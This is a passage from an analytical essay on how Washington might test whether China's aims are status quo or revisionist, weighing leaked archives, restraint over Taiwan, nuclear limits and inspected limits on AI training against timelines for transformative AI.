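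Leaders relied heavily on their own impressions of the people they met, including their mood and tone of voice. Neville Chamberlain and Lord Halifax used their impressions of Hitler to persuade the rest of the British cabinet to share their view of him. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change his mind about the Soviet Union, and made him more willing to believe Gorbachev's later concessions that required sacrifices. Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, recalled that he had to defer to the president, who had just met the Soviet leader, because Turner never had.

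Intelligence services counted weapons. Britain's military chiefs estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they used such figures to infer when it might choose to fight. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used the estimate to infer Soviet intentions.

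Costly acts did change some minds. Germany's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 convinced Chamberlain and Halifax that German aims were extremely hostile, and the invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's view of the Soviet Union. But Carter's first secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic, and Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought them expansionist after Gorbachev's concessions. Yarhi-Milo doesn't try to judge who was right about the adversary, so her study can't show that personal impressions are worthless, and Reagan's impressions served him better than Chamberlain's did.

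On this evidence, Donald Trump's personal impressions of Xi may influence American policy more than any inspection report. American officials could reduce the problem by writing down, before a test begins, how likely they think each result would be if China were a status quo power and if it were a revisionist one. A hawk who had given a revisionist China a 3% chance of making the concession would find it harder to say afterwards that he had expected it all along.

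### Why present aims may not last

Even perfect knowledge of Xi's intentions would cover only Xi, who is 73. Rosato considers future intentions much harder to judge than current ones, since leaders can be replaced or change their plans. In *What China Will Want*, Legro criticises both pessimists, who extrapolate from China's growing power to future revisionism, and optimists, who extrapolate from its growing trade to future contentment. If a country's aims depend on which ideas prevail at home, they can change fast, as when the Soviet Union changed course within about four years under Gorbachev. A sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI might discredit the idea that China benefits from being patient, and a sudden American one might discredit the idea that China can be safe without confronting the United States.

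A shift in power can cause conflict even if nobody's aims change. Fearon pointed out in 1995 that a rising state may be unable to make a believable promise not to use its future strength, because nobody could enforce it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes how both sides may prefer such a guarantee to war but know that it will be worthless once the rising state is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the danger depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the shift is large and fast enough, the state that is weak today is certain to want to break its promise later, and its rival may foresee this and act while it is still the stronger one.

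Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 100 in each of two periods. The stronger state could fight now and get 60 in each period after subtracting the war's losses, or 120 in total. If it doesn't fight, its rival will be so strong by the second period that the rival will concede only 10. Even if the rival gave up everything in the first period, the stronger state would get only 110, so it does better by fighting. If the shift in power were smaller and the rival would still concede 40 in the second period, the stronger state could get up to 140 without a war, and the two could reach a deal even though neither was any less greedy.

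Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro are more hopeful about power shifts that come from weapons programmes, which they say cause most of the large and rapid ones. Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that their model always ends in peace if a state's decision to invest is perfectly visible, because the state knows that its rivals would attack and so doesn't invest. War is possible only if the state could invest in secret. The result supports inspections, but it depends on a threat of preventive war that would be hard to believe between two countries with nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing would more likely threaten sanctions or a race.

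AI could bring a shift of the kind Powell describes. If AI systems took over most AI research, a lead of a few months might widen faster than the country behind could respond, and the leader might soon design better weapons and break into its rival's networks. Nuclear weapons show that one technology can cause such a shift. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It didn't use them to subdue the Soviet Union, but Stalin still hurried to build his own.

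The shift could also be slower, because factories still have to build drones and ships, and rivals can steal or copy software. China's nuclear missiles would still deter an attack, unless AI helped the United States find them first. No one knows how these effects will balance, but the chance of a large, fast shift is high enough for both governments to plan for it.

The United States is ahead in AI, so the first such shift would probably favour it. An American promise not to use that lead to break China's nuclear deterrent or bring down the Party might then be harder to believe than a Chinese promise. Chinese leaders who already think the United States wants to overthrow them would have little reason to trust that promise. Their reaction might look aggressive even if they wanted only to keep what they have.

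### How much time there may be

Forecasts of transformative AI vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. The later survey asked about a more demanding milestone than transformative AI, and progress since then makes its date look late. Anyone planning a test of China's aims should therefore care most about what it could show within two to five years.

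The times in this table are rough estimates, counted from when both governments decide to try. The estimate for nuclear limits draws on Cold War negotiations. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms took two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles took six years, from 1981 to 1987, including a long break.

| Test | Time to a useful result | If transformative AI arrives around 2030 |
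|---|---|---|
| Inspected limits on AI training | One to three years | Possibly in time |
| Nuclear limits | Three to six years | Probably too late, though early steps could help |
| Restraint over Taiwan | Five years or more, unless a crisis comes first | Weak evidence at best |
| Opened archives | Decades | Too late, apart from a lucky leak |

Inferring China's aims from its ordinary conduct would take even longer than most of these tests. Chubb found that decisions Beijing took between 1998 and 2000 didn't change its behaviour at sea until 2007, so a decision Xi makes now might not show until the mid-2030s.

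### Opened or leaked archives

The most direct evidence would be records of what Chinese leaders say to one another. Minutes of the Politburo's inner circle discussing what to do after taking Taiwan would be stronger evidence than thousands of published articles, especially if they recorded an argument and a decision. Several independent records that agreed would be stronger still.

Such records sometimes leak. In 2019 *The New York Times* published internal papers on the repression in Xinjiang, including secret speeches by Xi. But the Party rarely releases its files on purpose. China's foreign ministry began opening some of its older records in 2004, eventually including some from as late as 1965, but withdrew most of them about ten years later.

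A revisionist government could plant reassuring documents or keep its real plans off paper. Alarming documents can also mislead, because armed forces write plans for wars they never expect to fight. In 1930 the United States approved a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Even full access to a government's documents might not settle the matter. Rosato notes that historians who have Imperial Germany's documents still argue over whether it wanted security or hegemony.

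Outside experts could check a leaked Chinese document only if American intelligence agencies released enough of it, and that might expose the person who supplied it. If Beijing ever chose to open its recent files, it would expect to see American ones in return, including plans for defending Taiwan and for using a lead in AI.

### Restraint over Taiwan

Another year without an invasion is only weak evidence that China has no plan to take Taiwan by force. Yarhi-Milo defines an opportunistic state as one that wants more but won't act while the cost looks high, and such a state would also leave Taiwan alone for now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of no attack in a given year is 98 percent if China has no such plan and 90 percent if it is waiting for an opportunity. Five years without an attack would then lower the probability that China is waiting for an opportunity only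 from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

Chinese restraint would be much stronger evidence of status quo aims if an attack on Taiwan looked easy. If a war elsewhere tied down most American forces and China still reduced its military pressure on Taiwan, that would be hard to explain as waiting for a better moment. Cuts that take years to reverse, such as scrapping landing ships or destroying short-range missiles in front of inspectors, would also be hard to explain that way. Repealing the part of the 2005 law that authorises force would help somewhat, but the legislature could quickly restore it. A revisionist China could fake restraint with milder steps, such as pulling missiles back from the coast, since crews can drive them forward again within days, or stopping exercises until its forces were stronger.

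China's wider aims are also hard to infer from its behaviour over Taiwan. Yoder treats Taiwan as a bargaining dispute, in which a state gains by seeming more determined than it is, whereas on most other questions China gains by seeming milder than it is. Chinese threats may therefore exaggerate how ready Beijing is to fight for the island, and its promises elsewhere may understate what it wants. If China gave up using force over Taiwan, that would reveal a good deal about its attitude to war but less about whether it wants to lead Asia by other means.

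In return, Beijing would want fewer American arms sales to Taiwan, fewer official contacts with Taipei and a clear statement that Washington opposes Taiwanese independence. Glaser wrote in 2011 that the United States might have to revise its Taiwan policy if it couldn't otherwise keep good relations with China. The test would be very risky, because Taiwan would lack the withheld arms if China turned out to be revisionist. The people of Taiwan would bear most of that risk.

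### Nuclear limits

A Chinese promise to stop at some number of warheads would be informative only if China had planned to build more. With about 600 warheads, it could accept a ceiling of 1,500 and keep building as before for many years. A revisionist China could also sign a treaty while it was short of plutonium and leave once its new reactors had produced enough.

A more convincing agreement would restrict the weapons most useful for a war over Taiwan and least necessary for retaliation against the United States. The clearest example would be a ban on nuclear warheads for the DF-26 and similar missiles within Asia, with inspectors at the bases. If China wanted only to survive a first strike, it could accept the ban and keep its silos and submarines, but if it wanted a nuclear shield for an invasion, it would lose part of that shield. Because the DF-26 also carries conventional warheads,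 inspectors would have to look inside storage sites that China has never shown to outsiders.

China has so far avoided talks on arms limits, saying that the United States and Russia should first make deep cuts. In July 2024 it suspended its arms control discussions with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. Its refusal is weak evidence of its aims, because a frightened government with a small arsenal has good reason not to tell a stronger rival where its weapons are. In *Rethinking Strategic Stability with China*, Klingensmith (2026) suggests that China also resists arms control partly because others do not grant it the rank it believes it has. Her explanation relies on a rather sweeping idea of a single Chinese mindset, but Beijing would clearly be reluctant to accept a treaty that fixed China's place below the United States.

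The United States would have to limit what China fears, above all missile defences and weapons that can destroy silos, and openly accept that China can retaliate against American cities. Gorbachev showed how much a country can prove through such concessions. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors in. But the Soviet Union was declining, and Yoder's argument implies that a rising power would find it harder to convince others with the same concession.

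Japan, by contrast, accepted a naval treaty in 1922 that allowed it only three large warships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Its navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 a different government gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty. The leaders of 1922 may have been sincere, but they couldn't bind their successors.

### Inspected limits on AI training

Limits on AI training would test China's aims in the field that matters most here, and they might produce results soonest, because the largest training runs last months rather than years. Neither side could train a model above an agreed size, and each government would declare its big data centres and the number of advanced chips in them. Inspectors would count the chips, compare electricity use with the declared work, and check records of what the chips had been doing. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* recommends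 that governments use costly signals in AI policy, such as pledges that would harm them if they broke them. Admitting inspectors would be a stronger signal, because it would burden a government from the first day.

How much anyone learned about China's intentions would depend on where the governments set the limit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China can put 200,000 advanced chips into one training run and the United States can use 500,000. A limit of 300,000 would restrain only the Americans, so any Chinese government would sign. A limit of 100,000 would restrain both countries but erase the American lead, which a revisionist China might think worth the sacrifice. China's acceptance would be most convincing if the agreement kept the American lead, but a frightened China would be almost as likely as a revisionist one to refuse those terms. This is Kydd's narrow range again, and the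 negotiators would have to find it without knowing either side's true stakes.

The best evidence would therefore be the access China gives inspectors, more than the number set as the limit. If China let inspectors visit both military and commercial sites at short notice, and kept doing so after its own chips had improved enough for the limit to constrain it, a revisionist explanation would be hard to defend. If it agreed to a limit during a chip shortage and then restricted visits once the shortage ended, that would be evidence of revisionism.

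A revisionist power could cheat by spreading chips across many small undeclared sites, although training one model across distant sites is slower and leaves traces in network traffic. It could also obey the limit while its engineers learned to get more from the same number of chips. Or it could steal a finished American model and skip the large training run. The governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved, and guard their models better than American companies seem to have so far.

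The United States would have to accept the same inspections and hold back its own companies while they are ahead, which Trump was reluctant to do in September 2026. Beijing would probably ask for looser chip controls. These would make its restraint more meaningful, because it could then build the models it was promising not to build, but they would also leave it in a stronger position if the agreement collapsed. American laboratories would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. The two governments could start with something smaller, such as counting the chips at one commercial data centre in each country. That would prove very little about China's aims, but it would show whether inspection works before either side had to depend on it.

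Working inspections would also make China's motives matter less. If Washington could see within weeks that China had started a forbidden training run, it could respond before the balance of power changed, whether Beijing had acted out of fear or greed. China would gain the same protection against the United States.
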